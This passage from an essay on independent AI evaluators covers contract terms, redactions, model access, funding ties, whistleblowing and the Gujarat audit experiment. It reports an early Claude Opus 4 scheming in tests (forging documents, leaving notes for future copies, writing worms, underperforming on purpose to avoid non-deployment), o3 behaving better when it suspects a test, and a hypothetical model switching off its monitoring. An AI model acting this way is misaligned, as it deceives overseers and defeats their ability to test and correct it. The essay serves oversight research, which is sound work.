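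The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information will usually have more to redact. METR's November assessment drew on extensive private data, while Jurkovic and colleagues had relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so Anthropic was not necessarily more open in October. Even so, the old terms were worse, because if METR had found something that Anthropic wanted to hide, the public might never have learned that a review existed.

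METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table is the best sign readers can look for, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organizations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem. Readers mainly have to trust the evaluator's honesty when hidden evidence clearly points one way, but they also have to trust its judgment when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence.

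In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. She thinks this would make it harder for developers to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that there are limits. She worked on METR's investigation of an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and METR's report explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

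Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even someone who cares only about safety might agree with the November redactions, because publishing a faster way to do AI research could intensify the race between companies.

Companies have the strongest reason to redact trade secrets when the public has the most cause for concern. If AI is making a company's research much faster, the explanation of how is both valuable evidence of risk and a valuable trade secret, so even a company acting in good faith would redact it.

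A contract can reduce this problem by letting the evaluator publish its estimate of the speed-up, and the uncertainty around it, while the company keeps the techniques behind it secret. The contract can also require that the complete findings go to someone other than the managers who chose the redactions.

### What OpenAI's four evaluators may examine

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside the company. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that.

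| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
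| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about models used only inside the company |

These are sensible research projects, but none is a general judgment on whether OpenAI's products are safe. Suppose OpenAI changes a filter on an email agent just before launch, and the new filter lets the agent leak private records. All four evaluators could do excellent work without seeing the filter. Readers can notice such gaps by comparing the question the evaluator agreed to answer with the developer's claim about the evaluation. METR made this comparison easy by stating that its GPT-5 evaluation did not cover alignment, persuasion or deliberate misuse.

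An agreed scope can specify what material the evaluator examines and still leave it free to choose its questions. Within the chosen training run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more. This is much better than a fixed list of tests, because the evaluator can follow up anything odd it finds.

Goodfire has a different kind of arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Such work may well make models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some findings. But OpenAI should not present the work to the public as an independent check, and Goodfire should object if it does.

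Transluce has published the fullest terms of the four:

- From early December, its staff get six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that only the company uses, and can review selected internal tests and transcripts.
- They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
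- OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member.
- OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies the devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other private information.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the complete findings.

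The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the dangers of such models, and customers who use only released models can learn about those dangers only from published results. Sending the full findings to the board committee partly helps, because its members can act on a danger that the public never hears about. However, they belong to the organization that controls the company, and if they do nothing, Transluce may be the only outsider that knows about the danger.

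A developer that can approve an evaluator's staff could also use that power to reject the person most critical of it. OpenAI has a good reason to screen people who will handle its secrets, and Transluce's published terms allow it to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An evaluator should also report how many people the developer turned down, and for which of these reasons.

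### What employees say

Outside evaluators can study a company's documents for months and still miss something that all its employees know. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to them. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

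Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This rule might deter an employee from reporting something embarrassing. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

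Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI for an *attestation*, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

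When a company won't attest to a claim, letting the evaluator report the refusal but not the claim is a good compromise. It keeps the evaluator from publishing a rumor or one employee's misunderstanding, but still has consequences for a company that refuses to confirm something true. The contract should let the evaluator name the subject of the refused attestation. "OpenAI declined to attest to whether its monitoring ran continuously in January" would be useful to readers, who would learn very little from "OpenAI declined one attestation." Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

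### Access to the model

Testing a model through a chat window can mislead an evaluator, because models sometimes recognize a test and behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model suspected a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have seen only the 13.2% rate and might have thought the model was about half as deceptive as it was without those suspicions.

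Evaluators cannot always tell from a model's written reasoning whether it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model wrote this down in only 0.8% of cases.

For tests of whether people could lose control of a model, Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, a version with weaker safeguards and the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

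That last proposal lets readers compare the outside evaluation with the developer's system card. If the developer's staff examined the model's internal activations and the outsiders had only a chat window, the outsiders could not have confirmed the staff's main findings. More access doesn't make an evaluator competent, though. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

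### Time and computing costs

When access begins can matter as much as how long it lasts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside a company long before anyone plans to sell it. An evaluator that gets access two weeks before launch should not offer conclusions about the months before that.

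Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Both are longer than the ten business days METR had for some of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. But an evaluator can have enough time and still run out of money to use the model.

In October 2026, METR put the cost of model usage for a six-day investigation at about $400,000 and estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost $10 million or more. If $10 million were spread evenly over two months, $400,000 would pay for only two or three days.

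Few nonprofits can afford the model usage an evaluation requires, so developers often supply it free. That is reasonable, but a developer that can reduce the supply halfway through can also decide how thorough the evaluation is. The contract should therefore set a minimum amount before testing begins. The report should state the dates of access, the version tested, the number of trials and any tests the evaluator dropped for lack of time or computing power. If it gives only the number of weeks, readers may not realize that the study was very small.

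### Thresholds that leave room for argument

An evaluator and a developer can agree beforehand on the result at which the evaluator will advise a delay, much like a drug trial's stopping rule. But agreeing on a number alone may not prevent a dispute over whether it has been reached. Suppose METR and Anthropic had agreed that METR would advise slowing down if AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. METR's figure was 1.97, just short of doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic did not rule out a doubling. Both sides could have claimed that the agreement supported them.

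A better agreement would specify the indicator, who calculates it and how to treat uncertainty. For example, METR might advise slowing down unless it was 90% confident that the indicator was below two. Withholding evidence would then make that confidence harder to reach, so the developer would have a reason to share more.

For some dangers, nobody knows how to set a sensible numerical threshold. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. The contract can specify a procedure instead. For example, if the evaluator sees a model try to switch off its own monitoring, the developer might have to investigate and reply in writing before launch.

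Readers should check when the two sides agreed on a threshold. If it first appears in the same document as the result, the developer or the evaluator may have chosen it because the model passed.

### The evaluator's name and its departure

Developers bring in outside evaluators to build trust as well as to get test results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside experts partly to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". That is fine if the trust is deserved. But OpenAI named its four embedded evaluators in mid-November, before Transluce's staff had started, so anyone reassured by Transluce's name was relying on work it had not yet done.

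Transluce did well to publish its own account of the terms, including its lack of employee-level access, three days before OpenAI's announcement. An evaluator should get the right to publish such an account, to approve any sentence in which the developer uses the evaluator's name, and to correct a misleading statement without asking permission.

An evaluator's own rules can also prevent such corrections. METR has published parts of its confidentiality policy, which it described as accurate in February 2026. METR uses code names for unreleased models and tells staff not to comment on companies on the basis of private information. It also lists confirming that it does *not* have access to something as a possible slip, because people could work out from such denials what it does have. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but the last one, taken literally, would stop METR's staff from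 correcting someone who wrongly believed that METR had tested a particular model. An evaluator needs an exception for when silence would leave people falsely reassured.

The contract also has to cover what happens if the work ends early. The evaluator should keep the right to announce when its access ended, who ended it and what it had finished by then, and to publish the conclusions it had already reached. No contract term can fully answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can send METR away, but without these rights a developer could end an evaluation the day after a bad result and keep mentioning the evaluator in its marketing. Readers can notice a missing report only if the evaluator announced a start date and an expected end date at the beginning.

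### Terms below which an evaluator should decline

An evaluator should decline to lend its name to an evaluation unless the contract gives it at least these rights:

1. It can publish its overall conclusions without the developer's approval, and by a fixed date. If the conclusions concern a launch, that date should come before the launch.
2. It can describe the access it lacked, the attestations the developer refused and the redactions that affected its conclusions.
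3. The developer can redact only for reasons listed in the contract, and an unfavorable finding is not one of them. Someone outside the company's management gets the complete text.
4. It has enough access, time and computing power to answer the question it has agreed to answer. If it doesn't, the two sides choose a narrower question.
5. It approves how the developer uses its name and can publicly correct any misuse.
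6. Neither side can end the work silently.

A developer can hardly call most of these terms impossible. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's conclusions. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can report refused attestations, and that it will not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. It has also agreed to let a board committee see everything Transluce finds. No single arrangement clearly includes all six terms, but when a developer says that no company would accept a particular term, an evaluator can now point to a competitor's contract.

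METR's 2023 agreements would fail the first two conditions, and the Frontier Risk Report would fail the last. It was still reasonable for METR to let companies leave a first pilot without the public being told, because some might otherwise have refused to join, and METR told readers about this weakness. That justification will be much weaker when METR repeats the exercise, which it tentatively plans to do in late 2026. A company that wants credit for taking part should accept that people will learn if it leaves.

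The most important condition is that the developer cannot block the evaluator's conclusions, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic meets it. Someone making an important decision based on that assessment could still fairly ask to see the missing evidence, or ask a second evaluator to review it in confidence.

Thresholds are not on the list because the science is too immature for anyone to set a good one for every danger. Evaluators should ask for a threshold wherever they can measure the harm, such as when an agent leaks records. Requiring one for every risk would tempt both sides to choose something easy to measure over something important.

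If a developer rejects these terms, the evaluator can still offer private technical help, as long as the developer never uses the evaluator's name to reassure anyone. The evaluator should settle this before its staff see anything secret. Once they have, it may know about a danger it has promised not to reveal and have to decide whether to keep the promise.

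## What to do when the developer deploys against the findings

An evaluator with good terms can still fail to persuade the developer. Suppose it tells the developer of the clinics' email agent that the agent leaked patient records in 12 of 50 trials, and advises waiting until someone has tested a repair. The directors keep the launch date anyway.

The evaluator should first ask the developer why it went ahead. The developer may have run more tests or repaired the fault since the evaluation, and then there may be nothing left to protest. If the reasons are poor, the evaluator can object privately, write to the board, disagree in public, correct misuse of its name, withdraw or go to a regulator. Each step usually requires the evaluator to sacrifice more than the one before.

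### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for deception and sabotage in an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would keep it from being deployed.

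Apollo advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful. Apollo did not think it could cause a catastrophe, though. The model's schemes would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier versions of Claude at sabotaging other AI models.

Anthropic replied that the results largely matched its own. It blamed them mostly on the early version's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary prompt. Anthropic's staff then discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training data containing harmful system prompts, and they made several changes. Early versions had obeyed almost every prompt to deceive users, for instance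 by selling sham medical products. The final version obeyed such prompts about as rarely as older Claude models did.

Anthropic released that final version in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on it. Based on its own tests of similar situations, the company believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic overruled its evaluator. But Anthropic judged its own repair, when a second round of Apollo's tests would have been a better check. Apollo had also advised against using the early version internally, and outsiders can't easily find out how much Anthropic's staff used it.

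Apollo's advice became public because Anthropic printed it in the system card, which is where Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) got it. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* also shows extracts from the transcripts, so readers can judge some of the behavior for themselves. It would be hard to blame Apollo for anything the released model did, because Apollo had warned the developer clearly and customers could read both the warning and the fact that nobody had repeated the tests.

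Another developer might have kept the same warning private. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that evaluators' pre-release findings were under non-disclosure agreements or needed its approval. It also had the final say over its system cards, though it showed evaluators its summaries of their work before publication.

### No public case of an overruled evaluator

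There seems to be no public case of a developer launching a model after an outside evaluator objected to that version. The nearest is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. The Sun Journal reported that testers compressed the safety evaluations into one week, but the complaints came from OpenAI's own employees.

This is weak evidence that developers listen, because under the agreements common in 2023 and 2024, often only the developer would have been free to disclose that it had overruled an evaluator.

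Evaluators also seldom give advice as blunt as Apollo's. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was honest about this limit, but if an evaluator never says which result should stop a launch, the developer can hardly overrule it by launching.

### Objecting inside the company

An evaluator can object privately with almost no effort or risk. It should put the objection in writing, name the version it tested and say what would change its mind, so that the developer has something specific to do or refuse. For the email agent, the evaluator could advise against launch until 300 trials of the new filter produce no leaks.

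An evaluator has almost no excuse for withholding a danger from the people best able to remove it. The main risk is that the evaluator tells them and then feels it has done its duty. It has not concealed the danger, but it can still become complicit later, for example by approving a positive statement for the launch announcement.

Managers may have softened the finding before it reached the directors, so the next step is a written dissent to the board. One page that gives the figure "12 of 50" is enough, along with a request that the minutes record the dissent. Transluce already has a similar route to a board committee at OpenAI, and under the White House Accord, external auditors would have one too.

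A dissent to the directors can change the decision, and if it doesn't, they can't claim later that nobody told them. It may also annoy the safety staff the evaluator bypassed. They may then share less next time, which matters because much of what an evaluator learns comes from people who are willing to talk. Still, if the evaluator suspects that the directors have seen only a milder version of its finding, staying quiet makes it partly responsible for their ignorance. The dissent matters much less if they already have the full finding.

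### Disagreeing in public

Besides warning customers, a public statement can make a developer improve a weak safety argument, as METR's work in 2026 shows.

In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

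METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the original. This is good practice. A developer deserves credit for repairing its argument after criticism, but readers should still be able to see what the evaluator objected to.

The disagreement in November was about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test in Anthropic's current policy. The company must observe or expect its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI's contribution must be a plausible explanation for the faster improvement. Cotra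 adds that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

METR's two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. METR did not object to a launch, so this isn't a case of deploying against an evaluator's advice either. But if a company is slow to accept a first warning, outsiders have some reason to worry about how it will treat the next one.

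"Plausible" was also the right word. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment gave a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold. METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models that summer.

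Cotra went further than her employer, METR, and wrote that the threshold already looked crossed. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, and she said she was giving her own opinion. Other evaluators could encourage their staff to do the same. Someone who has seen only the public evidence can say bluntly what she thinks it shows without revealing secrets, as long as readers know she has seen nothing else.

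An evaluator that disagrees in public may turn out to be wrong, and it risks not being invited back. But if its contract lets it publish and it says nothing while clinics connect their records to the system, it bears some blame for thefts that a warning would have prevented. If the contract forbids publication, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep its promise not to publish.

### Correcting misuse of its name

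If the developer announces that outside experts have "rigorously tested" the email agent and names the evaluator, the evaluator can usually respond without revealing any findings: "We tested an earlier version. We have not approved the version on sale, and customers should not treat our involvement as evidence that it is safe." The evaluator should ask the developer to correct the announcement the same day and publish its own statement if the developer refuses.

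A correction won't stop the launch, and it will lead readers to guess that something is wrong. The developer may complain that the evaluator has leaked its conclusion by hinting at it. But the developer used the evaluator's name publicly first, so it has little ground for objecting to an accurate description of the evaluator's role.

An evaluator that skips this step is much more to blame, because its reputation then leads people to take the risk. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* offers a further reason. Someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students is obliged to report it, and on this view the failure to speak is itself what makes the person complicit. Critics could reasonably reply that an outside evaluator owes clinics no such duty if its work isn't publicly known, but this reply is much weaker once customers are relying on its name.

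### Leaving or staying

An evaluator that withdraws loses its access, and withdrawing does not undo a report that the directors have already used. If it leaves silently, the developer may keep mentioning the earlier tests to clinics that don't know the evaluator has left.

Aid agencies faced a much harder version of this choice in 1994. After Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, well over a million Hutu fled to camps in Zaire and Tanzania. Many of the killers went with them. Former officials, soldiers and militia leaders took control of the camps, diverted aid, attacked refugees who wanted to go home and prepared to resume the war. Aid workers were keeping families alive but also, against their wishes, sustaining people who had organized the genocide.

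The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, decided to leave in November 1994 and publicly explained why. By then the worst of the epidemics that had killed tens of thousands of refugees that summer was over, so fewer people would die for lack of its doctors. MSF's Belgian and Dutch sections stayed because refugees still needed care and the two sections hoped to press for change from inside. They left in 1995, after too little had improved, while many other agencies stayed longer.

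Neither the agencies that left nor those that stayed got the killers out of the camps. Other agencies could take over the work of those that left, and governments would not send a force to separate the armed men from the refugees. The United Nations refugee agency paid Zairian soldiers to keep order from early 1995, which made the camps safer from day to day but left the camp leaders in place. In late 1996 Rwandan troops and their Zairian allies attacked and broke up the camps in Zaire.

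The case for leaving is stronger for an AI evaluator than it was for MSF, because refugees could die without food and medicine, while a developer's customers mostly lose information when an evaluator goes. If the developer ignores the findings and forbids publication, customers weren't getting that information anyway. But an evaluator that is still getting faults fixed has a good reason to stay, as MSF's doctors did while people were dying of cholera.

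MSF's French section could also explain publicly why it left. An evaluator whose contract forbids this can make only a much weaker protest. Developers can replace evaluators too. In October 2026, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and was talking to several other organizations. If METR left in protest, the remaining evaluators might carry on without knowing why it had left, so an evaluator that leaves should tell the others as much as its contract allows.

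An evaluator that decides to stay should write down what it expects to achieve and by when. In the email case, it might stay for three weeks to test the filter and leave if the developer refuses the test or ignores the result. Without a deadline, it can end up staying indefinitely, since there will always be another model to test and another repair to hope for. While it stays, it can insist that the developer stop naming it in public.

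How much blame an evaluator avoids by withdrawing depends on when it withdraws and how publicly. An evaluator that leaves before the announcement and has its name removed has contributed little to the launch. One that leaves quietly a month later has stopped adding to the harm, but it is still responsible for the reassurance it gave and has not corrected.

### Reporting to a regulator

A regulator may be able to stop a deployment that the evaluator cannot. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, so a well-documented report to the office is about as close to a veto as an evaluator can get. A report can work only if the launch breaks EU law, and an investigation may take months.

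American evaluators have fewer authorities to report to. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so Apollo's results on Claude Opus 4 would probably not have qualified. If a developer tells investors that its product passed outside tests when it failed them, the evaluator can report this to the SEC.

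Congress can also demand evidence. Mowshowitz thinks it should see METR's full findings on Anthropic, and he backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. A subpoena would spare the evaluator from having to decide whether to break a confidentiality agreement, because such agreements do not normally excuse anyone from complying. An evaluator can say publicly, without revealing any findings, that it would answer lawmakers' questions if compelled.

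Reporting can end the relationship with the developer and leave the evaluator with years of legal costs. No general law requires the evaluator to take that risk, whereas Section 10A requires financial auditors to. Morally, the evaluator's silence matters most when the danger is grave, the regulator could act and nobody else is likely to come forward.

### When an evaluator may break a promise of secrecy

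Sometimes an evaluator has objected at every level, the danger is serious and its contract forbids it to tell anyone outside. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for a similar choice, that of an employee who is thinking of exposing an employer. TU Delft presents them in an engineering ethics course, and Ethics Sage gives a shorter version:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
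2. The employee has reported the danger to a superior and made the moral concern clear.
3. If the superior does nothing, the employee has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial person.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the personal risk.

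De George thought the first three conditions made whistleblowing permissible, and that all five made it a duty. An evaluator will often meet the fourth more easily than an employee would, because its job is to produce documented evidence. The fifth, a good reason to believe that going public will bring change, is harder to meet. An evaluator that expects a public warning to change nothing may speak, but on this theory it doesn't have to.

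In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues that this standard theory is inconsistent with what people know about actual cases. Under the theory, speaking out is a duty to prevent harm with little personal sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer terribly for it. Many reveal wrongs that injured nobody, and they often speak too late to prevent anything. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and the famous cases.

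Davis proposed that people must speak to avoid complicity. The duty applies when someone works voluntarily for a legitimate organization, learns through that work that the organization is doing something seriously wrong, and has good reason to believe that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it. Davis also required those beliefs to be true, but the duty applies whether or not the revelation would succeed.

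The two theories can give opposite answers about the email agent. Suppose the evaluator reported the leaks honestly, the developer never mentions the evaluator's name, and a public warning would probably persuade clinics to wait. The evaluator contributes nothing to the launch, so Davis's theory gives it no duty to speak, while De George's five conditions may well require it to. Suppose instead that the developer is using the evaluator's name to sell the agent, and that the clinics have already signed contracts and would ignore a warning. De George's fifth condition isn't met, but Davis's theory would require the evaluator to speak.

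Davis's theory is the better guide to what an evaluator owes because of its own involvement, but it is too narrow to use alone. An evaluator could satisfy it by getting its name removed and then leave thousands of patients exposed to a danger it could easily have described. De George's conditions address that danger directly, but an evaluator with three days until launch may not have time to try every internal route first. It should be enough that the evaluator told someone who could stop the launch, and that person refused or did not answer by a reasonable deadline.

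Both men wrote mainly about members of an organization. An outside evaluator is not a member of the developer's organization, though an embedded evaluator comes close. The theories also apply directly to the evaluator's own staff. If the evaluator's director agrees to change "12 of 50 trials" to "occasional errors", the researcher who ran the trials is an employee whose work is helping to deceive people.

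Breaking a promise of secrecy may also lead developers to give every evaluator less access, a risk that neither set of conditions covers. This is a good reason to disclose no more than necessary, and to go to an authority or the affected clinics before going to the press. But when people are about to suffer serious harm, the risk is a poor reason to stay silent, because access is valuable mainly for preventing such harm.

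### Which laws protect outside evaluators

European law protects outsiders much better than American law does.

| Law | Does it cover an outside evaluator's staff? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers | Reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a developer's employees who work on serious safety risks | Reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of the law |
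| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, in some cases, if they work for a contractor to a listed company | Reports of fraud against shareholders and some other kinds of fraud |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, any individual | Confidential disclosure of a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |

Under the EU directive, a person who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and nobody can waive this protection. Such reports usually go to a public authority. The directive also protects someone who goes to the public if the authority has failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. It also covers the organization the person works for, and it counts cancelling a service contract as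 retaliation. An American evaluator that tested an American developer's model in California could not be sure of these protections, even if the developer sells the product in Europe.

California's exclusion of outsiders looks deliberate. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed the most serious risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect independent contractors as well as employees who report AI dangers.

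Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections have covered contractors' employees since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, but they deal with fraud, and a company can launch a dangerous product without defrauding anyone. They also mainly protect people's jobs, and a METR researcher would not usually fear being fired by METR for reporting a developer. The developer is more likely to retaliate by never inviting METR back, and American law does little about that.

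SEC rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. To cover other dangers, an American evaluator should ask for a clause stating that a report to a public authority does not breach the contract. If it has already signed without one, it should take the evidence to its own lawyer first.

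## How to make an evaluation organization independent of developers

A developer may pay an evaluator, choose it over competing evaluators and control its access to the model, so the developer can do real harm to a candid evaluator by no longer inviting it back. The evaluator's staff may also own shares in the developer, hope to work there or have close friends who do. A remedy for one of these ties often leaves the others in place.

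### Payment

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market price, within limits set out in its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any job in which its pay depends on the results, as well as separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

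Apollo's rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year. An evaluator with ten clients can survive the loss of a client more easily than one with two, so evaluators that charge fees should publish the share of their income that comes from each developer.

METR avoids this problem but accepts free model usage. Gyges notes that usage is the main thing AI companies sell, and that the usage METR receives would be worth many millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with free usage, and it has to run a model to test it. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, so a developer that cut it off would disrupt work unrelated to evaluating that developer. METR could reduce this dependence by accepting free usage only for evaluations and buying the rest.

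An evaluator's donors can have ties to developers. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Gyges, the program got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

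An indirect donor has much less control over METR than a client would, and METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Still, a donor whose wealth rises with Anthropic's value has a stake in what METR finds. METR already names many of its supporters, and it could also disclose which of the largest ones have big investments in companies it evaluates.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture, one of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The fee probably matters little to a company as large as Accenture, but its other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. In December 2025 the two companies announced that they would train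 about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and sell services built on it. An evaluator that also sells the product has a reason to want favorable results, much as Arthur Andersen had a reason to protect the consulting fees Enron paid it.

### Selection and the Gujarat experiment

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, so an agency that rated strictly risked losing the business.

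The strongest evidence on how to make evaluators independent comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required many factories to get regular audits from outside firms, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

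The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. Each factory got an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever it reported.
3. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

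Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the rules.

Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully on factories in the reformed system than on factories that had hired them, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

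The reform also led factories to cut their air and water pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). That average is modest, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A simple model suggests that they work better together. An evaluator that cares only about money will soften a bad report if:

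**q × B > p × L**

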